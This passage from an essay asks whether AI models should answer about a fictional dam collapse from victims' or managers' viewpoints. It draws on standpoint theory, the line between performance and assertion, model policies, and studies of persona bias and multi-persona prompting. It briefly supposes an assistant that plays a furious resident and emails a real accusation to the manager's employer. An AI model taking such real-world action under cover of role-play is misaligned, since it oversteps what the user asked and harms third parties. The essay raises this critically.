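Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom an all-white jury disbelieves despite the evidence. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it, and it has none partly because people like them had little influence over its shared vocabulary. Fricker gives the example of Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's repeated advances. She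 had no accepted name for her reason, so she wrote "personal" when she applied for unemployment benefit, and she lost her claim. Women with similar stories then met to compare them and settled on the term "sexual harassment".

Both kinds of injustice can reach an assistant through what it reads. If an inquiry discounted the residents' warnings and relied on the operator's engineers, a summary of its report will do the same. The lack of a word for an experience is harder to spot. In the early 2000s, after talking to residents near open-cut coal mines, the Australian philosopher Glenn Albrecht coined "solastalgia" for the distress of people whose home landscape changes around them. Before that, each resident had to describe the feeling without a shared word for it, and a list of the mines' effects could easily have left it out.

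### Why the default answer already has a position

The default answer about the dam reads as though nobody wrote it. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) challenge that impression in *From Bias to Positionality*. They think "bias" is the wrong word for much of what language models do, because bias means deviation from a standard. The law can supply a standard for decisions about jobs or loans, but there is no official unbiased paragraph to compare with a model's paragraph about a disaster. They borrow an example from debates over websites that require real names, where asking whether the rule is biased skips the questions of who decides what a real name is and whether the site needs the rule.

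Murray-Rust and colleagues instead propose "positionality", the position from which somebody speaks, which the speaker can state and own and others can challenge. They contrast three accounts of where a model speaks from. They attribute to the companies the view that it speaks from nowhere, as an even-handed instrument. Neuman, whom they cite, suggests that it speaks from everywhere, because it contains representations of many social identities without living any of them. Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that it speaks from somewhere, and that the supposed view from everywhere is also a view from somewhere, whose origin has been forgotten. Even if all human writing were a view from everywhere, each model learns from one selection of it.

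The position builds up in layers, starting with the choice of training text, followed by the raters' preferences, the companies' instructions and the user's own conversation. At each layer, the paper distinguishes between who the makers are, what they intend and what the system does, because these do not always match. For example, the makers of C4, a large collection of web text for training models, tried to remove harmful content, but their filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people.

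One argument for viewpoint prompts is that companies, regulators and courts produce much of the formal record of an industrial accident. If training also favours a measured tone, an assistant may write "shortcomings in inspection and oversight", a phrase the regulator might use in its own annual report. The default answer is then close to the institutions' view but isn't labelled as such. Asking for the resident's view brings in what the institutions had reason to leave out. On this argument, the two answers differ because the default answer was at fault from the start.

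Readers' trust makes this more serious. Standpoint theorists mostly worried about people who get less credibility than they deserve. Murray-Rust and colleagues extend the idea to models, which they argue get more credibility than they have earned because machines seem objective, the exchange feels like a conversation and large companies stand behind them. A homeowner who would discount a press release from the regulator may accept the same wording from an assistant. An answer from the resident's perspective at least shows that there is another way to tell the story.

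The paper doesn't claim that models are people or that anyone should treat them as people. It denies that they are accountable speakers and says that they "have only read", with no lived experience. It applies positionality to them because users respond to their output as speech, and it makes no claim about a model's inner life. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and it doesn't argue that a model speaking as a victim will be more accurate than the same model speaking as itself. It recommends that people who build and deploy models take responsibility for the positions they have built in, so that others can contest them. The paper also questions whether it is ethical to take a concept that marginalised people developed and apply it to corporate machinery. It defends doing so on the grounds that the concept helps to diagnose excess trust in the machinery.

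The argument that no default is neutral is sound, but it doesn't show how slanted any particular default is. The candid version of the dam answer also takes a position, because it treats the inquiry's findings as the baseline. But the resident, the manager and the regulator could all check it against the report, so taking a position needn't make an answer wrong. The argument would also support asking for the mine manager's view, which differs from the default answer just as much, so preferring the resident's view requires a further reason.

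### The bias paradox

Philosophers call this difficulty the bias paradox, a term from Louise Antony. If all knowledge is situated, it is hard to see how being situated can count against the default answer or in favour of the resident's. Kristina Rolin described the tension in Harding's work in a 2006 paper. Saying that some positions yield less distorted views requires a standard of impartiality, but the claim that all knowledge is partial seems to rule out such a standard.

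Harding replies that all positions limit what people can see, but not equally or on the same subjects. She rejects the idea that a claim and its denial can both be true for different people. Sexist and feminist accounts of the same facts usually conflict, she says, just as flat-earth and round-earth accounts do. Rolin's own solution is that justification depends on context. Inquirers may rely on a claim until somebody gives a specific reason to doubt it, and then they must defend it. Comparing two accounts then requires only some common ground for the dispute at hand.

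In the dam case, the inspection log could serve as common ground. If the resident and the manager both accept it, an account that explains the log is better than one that leaves it out, regardless of either person's position. I think this answers the paradox, but the standards that vindicate the resident on the inspections also count against the resident on the crack, and they are the same standards that the constancy view relies on. The resident's position helps in deciding what to look for, but it adds no further weight to the claim once the evidence is in.

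### Does suffering a harm bring knowledge of it?

In "Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?" (2023), the philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people often know more about their oppression than others do, but questions whether being oppressed is itself the source of that advantage. Dror argues that they know more because they tend to have relevant experiences and strong reasons to pay attention, and that nothing in principle stops other people from acquiring the same knowledge. A reporter who has spent ten years among the residents could understand the dam's history better than someone who moved in a month before the collapse.

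Wylie can accept most of this, since she already treats the advantage as contingent. On Dror's argument, if outsiders can in principle learn what residents know, an AI model isn't ruled out merely because it never lived below a dam. It also follows that if the advantage comes from experience and attention, telling a model that it is a resident doesn't help, because the label doesn't give it either one.

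In "Being-in-the-Room Privilege" (2020), Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University, objects to the common practice of applying standpoint theory by deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. Táíwò observes that the people who get into seminar rooms and boardrooms are seldom typical of the group, so deferring to them can leave the worst-off unheard while excusing everyone else from working out what is true. Táíwò also argues that suffering does not reliably make people wise.

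Táíwò's counterexample is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. The state's environmental agency insisted that the water was safe while residents reported that it wasn't. The residents needed to get the lead out of their water, and they made progress by organising and by working with scientists who tested it.

The problem is stranger for an assistant, because none of the people harmed are present. The closest substitute is the people whose words ended up in its training text. They probably wrote in a widely used language, or spoke to a journalist who did, and had the time and confidence to go on record. When an assistant gives extra weight to the view of "the resident", it may really be favouring the views of these people.

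Starting from the people harmed doesn't have to mean deferring to them. Flint is a good example of Harding's method because the residents' complaints showed where to look and the tests established what was in the water. Táíwò's objection counts against treating the resident's answer as a verdict, but not against treating it as a reason to investigate.

### Disagreement among the people harmed

By 1998 Hartsock was writing about feminist standpoints in the plural because she had decided that her earlier work gave too little room to race and class. The blog Love of All Wisdom argues that this change undermined the theory. The original version attributed insight to a particular kind of work. Once every marginalised group qualifies, the blog argues, that reason for expecting insight disappears, and the groups have little in common except the experience of not being believed, which everyone has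 at some time.

This is a strong objection to any general ranking of groups by how much they know, but it has less force when the claimed advantage has a definite source. People who lived below the dam saw the seepage, knew whether the sirens sounded, and dug through the mud afterwards. These are material facts about their lives in Hartsock's original sense, and they support claiming an advantage on questions about the collapse, but not on other questions.

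Even so, residents won't agree about everything. One family may want the managers in prison, while another depends on a wage from the mine and wants it to reopen. A tenant and a landlord have lost different things. Harding expects this. She wants research to start from many lives that are partly in conflict, and she thinks each can help to explain some part of the social order. She points out that anthropologists, mothers and negotiators think from several conflicting lives all the time.

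The prompt "You are a resident" works against this advice because it specifies one person. The model has to pick a resident or blend several, and the user can't see which it did. Asking what the residents would disagree about is closer to Harding's method.

Some events have victims on both sides. During the partition of India in 1947, violence drove Muslims towards Pakistan and Hindus and Sikhs towards India, and many people died on each side. A refugee from Lahore and a refugee from Amritsar were both harmed, and each may blame the other's community. Standpoint theory offers little help in choosing between them, because it compares people at the top and bottom of a hierarchy, and neither refugee ranks above the other. A user who asks for only one refugee's perspective has chosen a side, perhaps without meaning to.

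The theory does support starting from both. Their accounts of harm can usually go into the same answer, because the loss of a house in Lahore doesn't contradict the loss of a house in Amritsar. Their accusations may well contradict each other, and then only evidence about who did what can decide between them. Here too, an affected person's view is a better guide to the harm than to who was responsible for it.

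### What a model could inherit

A language model has been trained on witness statements, memoirs and interviews with survivors, but it hasn't lived through what they describe. That alone doesn't disqualify it, because people can start from lives that aren't their own. Harding points out that Hegel wasn't a slave and that Marx and Engels didn't do the kind of labour they wrote about.

However, Harding expects people who do so to listen closely to marginalised people, learn their history, criticise the institutions that disadvantage them, examine their own part in that disadvantage, and take real risks for those people's causes. A model can do a version of the reading and perhaps of the criticism, but it has nothing to risk. The prompt "You are a resident" involves none of this work, so the claim that a standpoint is an achievement counts against viewpoint prompts. At most, the model can repeat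 what residents, organisers and lawyers worked out for themselves and wrote down.

The claim about advantage applies only partly to a model. A model can learn some of what survivors know by reading their statements, but only what reached the record. Survivors may have been disbelieved, lacked the words for what happened, or had their accounts filtered out. If the dam collapsed last week, the model has read only about other dams. It can tell a user that people elsewhere lost wells, neighbours and insurance, which are useful things to ask about, but it has no testimony about what this dam's managers knew. If the user pastes in ten statements from actual residents, the model gains information that no persona could give it.

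The claim that knowledge is situated applies to AI almost unchanged, since it requires only that somebody selected the text and rewarded some answers over others, not that the model has experience. But it applies as much to the answer a model gives from a resident's perspective as to its default answer. Both come from the same training, and Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research in which a model's own position persisted when it was asked to adopt a persona. A model may also produce a caricature of the group, and whether it should speak for the residents at all is a separate question.

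One of Wylie's examples suggests why the exercise might still be worthwhile. Nearly half of those who attended a 1989 archaeology conference on gender disavowed any connection with feminism. On Wylie's account they hadn't achieved a feminist standpoint, but the women's position as newcomers to a male-dominated field was enough for them to raise questions about the past that their colleagues had neglected. The comparison is loose, because those women occupied the new position and a model only imitates one. But a question can be useful wherever it comes from, as long as somebody checks the answer. The resident's lines about the licence and the crack should both be checked, and the inquiry supports only the one about the licence.

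## The case for treating an adopted viewpoint as a performance

On the third view, the assistant hasn't vouched for the resident's lines, because the user asked it to play a character, so it doesn't make sense to check them against the inquiry. If the assistant blames the operator when speaking as a resident and then hedges in its own voice, the two answers don't conflict, because only the hedged one is its own claim.

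The German logician Gottlob Frege wrote in 1918 that an assertion made on stage is only an apparent assertion, just as stage thunder is only apparent thunder. So an actor who confesses to a murder in a play and denies it offstage hasn't contradicted himself.

### Four kinds of speech

What people can fairly hold against a speaker depends on what the speaker was doing with the sentence.

| Kind of speech | A line about the dam | What the speaker answers for |
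|---|---|---|
| Sincere assertion | "The operator skipped two inspections, and the regulator extended its licence anyway." | Whether it is true |
| Attributed report | "Many residents believe the managers knew about the crack." | Whether residents believe it |
| Advocacy | "A company that skipped two inspections deserves no benefit of the doubt about the crack." | The facts behind the argument, but not the conclusion as a personal opinion |
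| Performance | "The managers knew about the crack", spoken as a resident | Whether it suits the character |

Advocacy on request and performance both consist of performative assertions, statements that speaker and listener understand are not the speaker's own claims. The words alone often don't show whether an assertion is sincere or performative. A witness could say "The managers knew about the crack" sincerely, and an actor could say it on stage.

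This view fits how people already use assistants. A union representative may want to rehearse a meeting with the mine's manager, and a novelist may need a resident who is wrong about something. If every character had to speak with the assistant's own degree of confidence, the manager would have to say, "It is disputed whether I knew about the crack." A real manager would not say that, so the rehearsal would not help the representative prepare.

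### Who is speaking when a model plays a part

An actor returns to their own opinions after the show, but it is less clear what a language model returns to. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds address this in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, the source of the comparison with 20 questions, by distinguishing a simulator from its simulacra. The simulator is the language model together with the procedure that picks each next word and the interface the user types into. The simulacra are the characters it generates, such as the resident and the manager.

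The simulator is more powerful than any of its characters because it can generate all of them and none exists without it. But it is also passive, and in that sense weaker than a character, which can at least appear to have beliefs and goals. On this account, the simulator differs from an actor because it has no opinions of its own to return to when the performance ends.

The three authors take the idea further than the third view requires. They write, "With a dialogue agent, it is role-play all the way down," which makes the helpful assistant one more character. The default answer about the dam would then be a performance too, and nothing in how the model works would mark it as the model's own claim.

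The distinction can instead be defended on social grounds. A press secretary's statement from the podium commits the government, whatever the secretary privately thinks, because the government chose that person to speak for it. An assistant's default voice has a similar status because its developer trains it to be accurate and offers it to the public as a source of information. The developer doesn't back the resident character in this way. The assistant's "own claim" then means a claim that the developer invites people to rely on, whether or not it matches any private belief.

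But Shanahan and colleagues also think the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once role-play can affect the world, through the user or through tools such as email. An assistant that plays a furious resident and emails the manager's employer has sent a real accusation. Under a similar rule in the October 2026 *Model Spec*, quoted by Mowshowitz, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation.

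### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

Both companies' policies are close to the third view. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* tells the model to go along with role-play and creative work "without attempting to impose an objective point of view", and allows most persuasion on request. If a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the model should argue for taxes, and OpenAI considers it a violation if the model replies that it isn't there to convince anyone. In another example, the model supplies fake government statistics for a user's satirical article. OpenAI explains, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth."

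The satire example is easy because the user has openly asked for falsehoods. A request to speak as a resident is harder because the same words could come from a novelist or from someone trying to understand a real collapse.

OpenAI was stricter about ChatGPT, its own consumer product, where people expect objectivity. The 2025 edition barred third parties who customised it from introducing "biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions". A mining company's customised ChatGPT that never mentioned the skipped inspections would break this rule. The rule doesn't cover a manager character that users request for themselves.

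OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 revision that clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. A role can include such a premise, as in "You are a resident who saw the managers examine the crack." Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October edition have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Role-play about a real disaster is one such case.

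Anthropic's exemption for role-play and commissioned arguments also covers brainstorming and answers within a framework that is clear from context, so Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it. Anthropic compares Claude to an actor who can play many parts while keeping the same underlying values.

Mowshowitz treats honesty as a hard constraint with rare exceptions, which include playing devil's advocate or another character. Another is the board game Diplomacy, in which the players have agreed that they may lie to each other. The comparison shows why the exception is acceptable. Everyone at the table knows the rules, and a player who later told the same kind of lies in a business deal couldn't use those rules as an excuse.

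### When only the character mentions a true fact

Suppose the resident's answer includes the licence extension but the default answer does not. Calling the resident's answer a performance may clear it of dishonesty, but that doesn't excuse leaving the extension out of the default answer.

Although the user eventually reads a true and important fact, a user who takes the performance as intended has no reason to believe it. The resident mentions the licence and the crack one after the other, in the same tone, and if the lines are only a performance, the user should discount both.

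A sentence out of character would solve this: "The inquiry confirmed the licence extension, but not that the managers knew about the crack." Historical novelists often add a similar author's note separating what they found in the archive from what they made up. The assistant's sentence would make the performance slightly less immersive, so a novelist writing about a fictional dam might turn it off, but it should probably be included by default when someone asks about a real one.

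### When a reader mistakes the character for a witness

A performance depends on an understanding between the assistant and the user who asked for it, which other readers may not share. If the user copies the resident's answer into a social media post and leaves out the prompt, readers will mistake "I no longer have neighbours" for the testimony of a real person who lived below the dam and is grieving.

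People have passed off invented testimony without AI. In 1995 a writer using the name Binjamin Wilkomirski published *Fragments*, supposedly a memoir of a childhood in Nazi camps. It won prizes before the journalist Daniel Ganzfried reported in 1998 that the author had spent the war in Switzerland. Such cases can hurt real survivors, because people who have been fooled once may be slower to believe a true account.

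Most of the blame for the copied post belongs to the user who removed the context, but a developer can easily foresee this. A warning above the text gives little protection, because people can copy the text without it. Writing "a resident might say that the managers knew" is safer because the attribution is part of the sentence, but it turns the performance into a report and loses some of its force. If an assistant should decline a plain request for something harmful, it should also decline to provide it through a character.

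### Speaking for others

A further objection is that speaking for other people can disempower them, even if nobody mistakes the character for a witness. The philosopher Linda Alcoff described this problem in "The Problem of Speaking for Others" (1991). One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a 1988 book fair in Montreal, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because they found her books disempowering for Indigenous authors, and she agreed.

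The writers' complaint was about whose accounts publishers and readers were paying attention to, so it applied even if no one mistook Cameron for a Native woman. The performance view can answer the charge that a model lies when it says "We lost 40 homes", but that answer doesn't address this complaint. If a journalist can get a moving account in three seconds from a simulated resident who won't ask to check the quotes, the journalist has less reason to drive out to the valley and find a real resident.

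Alcoff accepts that people may sometimes speak for others, because keeping quiet can be a way to avoid responsibility and some people get a hearing only when somebody else speaks up. Alcoff points to Rigoberta Menchú, a K'iche' Maya activist who spoke for Indigenous communities across Guatemala during the massacres there. Alcoff wants would-be speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position affects what they say, whether they remain accountable for it, and what effect their words will have.

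A model is hard to hold accountable for what its character says. Menchú's neighbours could argue with her, but residents who dislike what the character says about them can confront only a company that did not write the line. An invented resident might take a real one's place in a submission to the inquiry, but not in a private rehearsal. If real residents have made statements, quoting them is usually better than inventing another resident.

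### The advocate's rule

Lawyers also speak on behalf of other people. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact to a court, but may decide what to emphasise and generally doesn't have to make the other side's factual case. The residents' lawyer could open with the skipped inspections, dwell on them, and argue that managers so careless about inspections probably ignored a crack as well, but couldn't make up an email that proves it.

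A sensible rule for viewpoint prompts about real events would let the character be angry and one-sided, but not contradict the record or present a disputed point as established. Following it often takes only a small change to the performance. Instead of "the managers knew about the crack", a resident could say, "Nobody will ever convince me they didn't know." The new line is just as bitter, but it is about the resident's conviction, so a reader who sees it out of context learns only that somebody is certain the managers knew.

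The comparison with lawyers has a weakness. Courts tolerate one-sided argument partly because another lawyer will argue the opposite and a judge will hear both. A user who asks only for the resident's view gets no opposing argument. Leaving things out is therefore harder to justify for an assistant than for a lawyer, unless the user already knows the other side or the assistant offers to supply it.

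### Whether a model can play the wrongdoer

A user could supply the missing opponent by asking the model to play the manager as well. That works only if the model can play both parts properly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, report a limit on the parts that models can play. They had models answer 406 questions as people with the demographic details of real respondents. The questions came from three large social surveys and a study of how people make risky choices. For each question, they ranked the options from least to most benevolent, where more benevolent means kinder, safer or more socially approved.

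The main measure gives option *i* out of *N* a weight of *i*/*N* and defines bias as the average weight of the model's answers minus that of the human answers. Suppose a question has four options and people split evenly between the second and third, for an average of 0.625. A model that always picks the third scores 0.75, so its bias is +0.125. Across 18 models, the average bias was 0.059 for social desirability (presenting oneself in an approved way) and 0.066 for aversion to harm. Each is only about a quarter of one step on a four-option question, but all 18 models were biased in the same direction on social desirability, and 17 were on aversion to harm.

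Li and colleagues then rewrote the personas to be antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm, and retested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini. A model playing these personas convincingly should have scored as less benevolent than the average person. The new personas lowered the scores for optimism about fairness, charitable readings of other people and emotional softening. But they failed to push the models below the human average on social desirability, helpfulness towards others and aversion to harm, and sometimes those scores rose slightly. The helpfulness result is the hardest to interpret, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash was already slightly below the human average on that measure with ordinary personas.

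The likely cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers compared Qwen2.5 models before and after such training and found that the bias had grown at four of the five sizes. This matters for the third view, which treats a character's lines as belonging to the character, because if every character comes out a little kinder and more cautious than the person it represents, some of the assistant's trained traits remain in the performance.

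The bias in the same three models also depended on the form of the request. It was largest when the models answered as themselves, smaller when they played a person, and smallest when they predicted which option that person would choose. Someone who wants to know how a mine manager thinks may therefore get a less biased answer by asking the model what a manager would say than by asking it to play one.

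The researchers propose a correction that needs no retraining. They ask the model each question twice, once with the persona and once with a neutral prompt, and reduce the weight of whatever it would have favoured anyway:

P*(answer) ∝ P(answer | persona) / P(answer | neutral)^α

The result is then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the model has a 60% probability of rejecting a risky shortcut as the manager and an 80% probability under the neutral prompt, an α of 0.5 gives a corrected probability of about 43% for the manager. Values of α near 0.5 brought all six kinds of bias close to zero in Qwen3-32B, while a value of 1 overcorrected several of them. The method requires the model's probabilities for a fixed list of answers, so it can't be applied directly to a paragraph about a dam.

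The study didn't test victims, and multiple-choice surveys are very different from free role-play. But if the same limit holds there, a model will portray the resident more fully than it portrays the worst sort of manager. It can play a grieving person who wants safer dams, but it may not be able to play a manager who looked at the cost of an inspection and decided to risk other people's homes instead. The user would get the milder manager from the invented example, who calls the losses awful and points to the licence. A user who compared the two performances might conclude that the collapse was an oversight when somebody had in fact chosen to take the risk. The residents' lawyer, rehearsing a cross-examination, would face an opponent who is too easy to beat.

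The limit could also distort how a model portrays victims. Some real residents may want revenge, or may blame a neighbouring village that had nothing to do with the dam, but a model might portray a more forgiving resident instead. So the resident's answer may be fuller than the manager's and still leave out part of what residents think.

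## The case for using viewpoints to correct one answer

A careful reporter covering the dam collapse would call the residents, the operator and the regulator, then publish one article under the reporter's own name. On the fourth view, an assistant should likewise use viewpoints while drafting, then give one answer in its own voice.

This view is appealing because a homeowner who asks one plain question would learn about the licence extension without knowing any prompting trick. Anyone who wants the assistant to play a role could still ask it to. But the view assumes that considering other viewpoints improves a judgement. Psychologists have tested this on people since the 1980s, and computer scientists have more recently tested versions of it on language models.

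### Experiments on people

Telling people to be fair does little to reduce their bias. In *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The researchers told some of them to be as objective as possible, and others to ask at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. The first group still favoured the study that supported their views and became more extreme in those views, while the second group did not. In a second experiment, people chose questions to find out whether a stranger had a particular personality, and thinking about the opposite personality made their questions less one-sided.

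Using viewpoints to correct an answer seems useful because it gives people a definite check to carry out. In the dam example, an assistant could ask whether it would accept a claim from the manager that had as little support as the resident's claim about the crack.

A first estimate also pulls later ones towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts resisted a suggested value better after listing arguments against it. In their second study, the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive, which suggests that the counterarguments countered the anchor's pull without removing it. If models behave similarly, an assistant that has already written "shortcomings in oversight" may stay close to that phrase however many viewpoints it then considers.

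Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000) studied stereotyping in *Perspective-taking*. Earlier research had found that people who try to suppress a stereotype can think of it more, because they have to keep it in mind to know what to avoid. In the first experiment, participants wrote about a day in the life of an elderly man in a photograph. Those who imagined the day from his position showed less stereotyping, both in what they wrote and on a task meant to detect associations they weren't aware of. In the third experiment, the researchers divided people into arbitrary groups, and taking the other group's perspective made people rate that group more highly.

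The second experiment suggests why this works. After taking an elderly person's perspective, participants described the elderly and themselves in more similar terms. Seeing others as more like oneself may make people kinder, but how accurately they read other minds is a separate question, and it is a poor way to learn what someone else knows. An engineer who imagines living below the dam may imagine a resident who thinks like an engineer.

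Another approach is to reason as if one didn't know one's own position. The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which place in it one will occupy. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) asked participants what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the people affected, before they made the actual decision. The exercise led more participants to choose the option with the greatest total benefit in all four cases tested: a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a choice between charities with real money, and a policy for self-driving cars. Ordinary perspective-taking didn't explain the effect.

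In a 2021 follow-up, *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people which policy for allocating scarce ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic they would prefer if they didn't know whether they were young or old. In samples of 414 and 1,276 people, the exercise shifted preferences towards saving younger patients. Older participants, who had opposed favouring the young, reversed their position.

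These were all decisions about what to do. A veil of ignorance can help someone decide how to share out compensation after the collapse, but it can't help them find out whether the managers knew about the crack. It might still help in choosing the assistant's general rules. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* discusses a proposal to select principles for AI this way, instead of judging case by case. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a resident, a manager or a regulator could reasonably accept the rule "name every party the inquiry found at fault".

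People also tend to reason better about other people's troubles than about their own. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) asked about half of 104 students in relationships to imagine that their own partner had been unfaithful, and the rest to imagine that a best friend's partner had. Those thinking about the friend scored about one point higher on a combined measure of wise reasoning, on which scores within each group typically varied by about 0.7 to 1 point. In a second experiment, with 120 students, the gap disappeared when people thought about their own case using their own name and "he" or "she" instead of "I". The same technique made no difference to reasoning about the friend.

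Grossmann et al. (2021) later found, in preregistered work, that reflecting in the third person improved wise reasoning compared with reflecting in the first person or without any instruction about pronouns. (Preregistered means that the researchers committed to their plan before collecting the data.)

An assistant doesn't live below the dam, so it may already have the distance that helped the students, though it can lose that distance by siding with the user. The measure of wisdom also fits this case poorly. People scored higher for recognising the limits of their knowledge and considering other perspectives, but also for seeking compromise. Compromise is sensible in a quarrel between friends, but it is the wrong aim when the inquiry found that the operator skipped two inspections, and one party says so while the other would rather not discuss it.

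### When taking a perspective doesn't help

In "Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion" (2019), Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker asked people to write arguments for a position they rejected. This exercise often makes people more open to the other side, but it worked less well when participants first imagined the perspective of someone who held the position. The researchers think participants then wrote arguments based on that person's values, and found the arguments unconvincing because they didn't share those values. A resident who imagines the manager's reasons might come up with "we had shareholders to think about" and end up angrier than before.

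Someone who takes another person's perspective can also take on stereotypes about that person. *Perspective takers behave more stereotypically* reports experiments in which people who took a professor's perspective did better on an analytic task and those who took a cheerleader's did worse. If something similar happens in a model, asking it to think as a resident could make its reasoning less careful as well as change which facts it notices.

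Imagining another's perspective sometimes has no overall effect. *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities* (Ladak, Wilks and Anthis, 2023) reports two experiments run for the Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to new groups. In the first, 271 people read about the life and slaughter of a farmed pig. In the second, 273 read about a future software copy of a human mind that worked in a factory until its owners shut it down. The researchers told some participants to imagine how the pig or the worker felt, told others to stay objective and detached, and gave the rest no such instruction.

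| Average moral concern, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagine its feelings | Stay objective | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.93 | 4.72 |
| Software minds | 3.95 | 4.04 | 4.05 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the samples were too small to detect slight effects. The instructions did change what people paid attention to. Imagining the pig's feelings produced more sympathy than staying objective, and people with more sympathy expressed more moral concern. But staying objective may have increased concern in some other way, which would have cancelled out the difference.

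Ladak and colleagues also cite a 2020 meta-analysis by McAuliffe and colleagues, who found that much of the usual effect of perspective-taking on sympathy arises because people in the comparison group are told to stay objective, which makes them less sympathetic than they otherwise would be. The analogy with assistants is loose, but training may push them towards detachment too. If so, part of the gap between the default answer and the resident's answer could come from the detached style, and asking for a less detached answer might close that part without a persona.

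### Perspective-taking prompts

*Walking in Others' Shoes* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply this research to models. The researchers had the model write a reply, then told it to treat the reply as a public comment and imagine five different audiences for it. The model imagined either how each audience would feel or, in a second version, how it would feel itself in their position. It then revised the reply once.

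Xu and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and on the Chinese model GLM-3. They had each model answer 25 times each of 1,604 prompts that tended to produce abusive text. The share of ChatGPT's answers that counted as toxic fell from 2.5% to 0.3%, which was lower than with either of two methods that relied on outside detection software. Increasing the audiences to ten or repeating the revision up to four times made some results worse. Results for bias were mixed on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

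The aim was to remove offensive language, which isn't the same as giving a candid answer. On one measure, more positive text about men and women counted as an improvement, and one version of the method raised ChatGPT's average score from 0.27 to 0.80. Another prompt quoted someone calling a presidential nominee "a dog" and "a pig". The continuation was a further insult with standard prompting and "individual" with one of the perspective-taking versions. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the revised text sometimes drifted from the prompt's meaning.

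If one of the five imagined audiences for the dam answer is the mine's manager, the revision may well change "skipped two inspections" back to "shortcomings". Asking how an answer will make people feel protects whoever dislikes the facts. It is better to ask which fact is missing for each audience.

### Multi-Persona Thinking

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, used viewpoints to work out an answer rather than to refine an existing one. The model answers a question once as a member of each of two contrasting groups (for example, a grandfather and a grandson) and once as a neutral member of the general public. Then, for three rounds, each persona reads all three answers and revises its own. Finally, the model drops the personas, reviews the arguments and gives one answer. The process takes 13 model calls per question.

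Their main test was the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The ambiguous version gives no more information, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. The other version adds that the grandson was struggling with the app.

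For ambiguous questions, the bias score is the share of answers that fit the stereotype minus the share that contradict it. If a model picks the grandfather in 12 of 100 such questions and the grandson in 4, its score is 0.08. For unambiguous questions, the score is the model's accuracy when the correct answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when it doesn't.

These are the accuracy figures for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model:

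| Model and method | Correct when the text doesn't settle it | Correct when the text identifies someone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, plain question | 60% | 90% |
| Llama 8B, told to consider both groups | 54% | 86% |
| Llama 8B, Multi-Persona Thinking | 91% | 88% |
| Llama 70B, plain question | 92% | 87% |
| Llama 70B, told to consider both groups | 80% | 68% |
| Llama 70B, reconsiders its answer from both groups' perspectives | 97% | 72% |
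| Llama 70B, majority vote of several plain answers | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 70B, Multi-Persona Thinking | 99% | 87% |

Simply telling the model to think from both groups' perspectives made it less accurate in every case. The full procedure did much better, and in the larger model it reduced the average bias score from 0.031 to 0.005. Most of the improvement came in the first round of discussion.

Without the neutral persona, the smaller model's average accuracy fell from 89% to 78% and its bias score rose to 0.075, about the same as with the plain question. Chen and colleagues connect this with earlier work in which two opposed personas became more polarised when left to argue. The result counts against consulting only the resident and the manager about the dam.

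The right-hand column covers questions where the text does say who had trouble or did wrong, so it is closer to the problem of a true accusation. When the larger model reconsidered its answer from both groups' perspectives, its accuracy on these questions fell by 15 points. It probably switched to "can't be determined" too often, since the same prompt improved its score on questions where that is the right answer. Multi-Persona Thinking avoided this drop but still did worse than a majority vote of plain answers. The smaller model's bias score on these questions also rose, from 0.071 to 0.088.

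Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only multiple-choice questions and took the two contrasting groups from labels in the benchmark. A user's question about a dam has no such labels.

### Hiding which side is the user's

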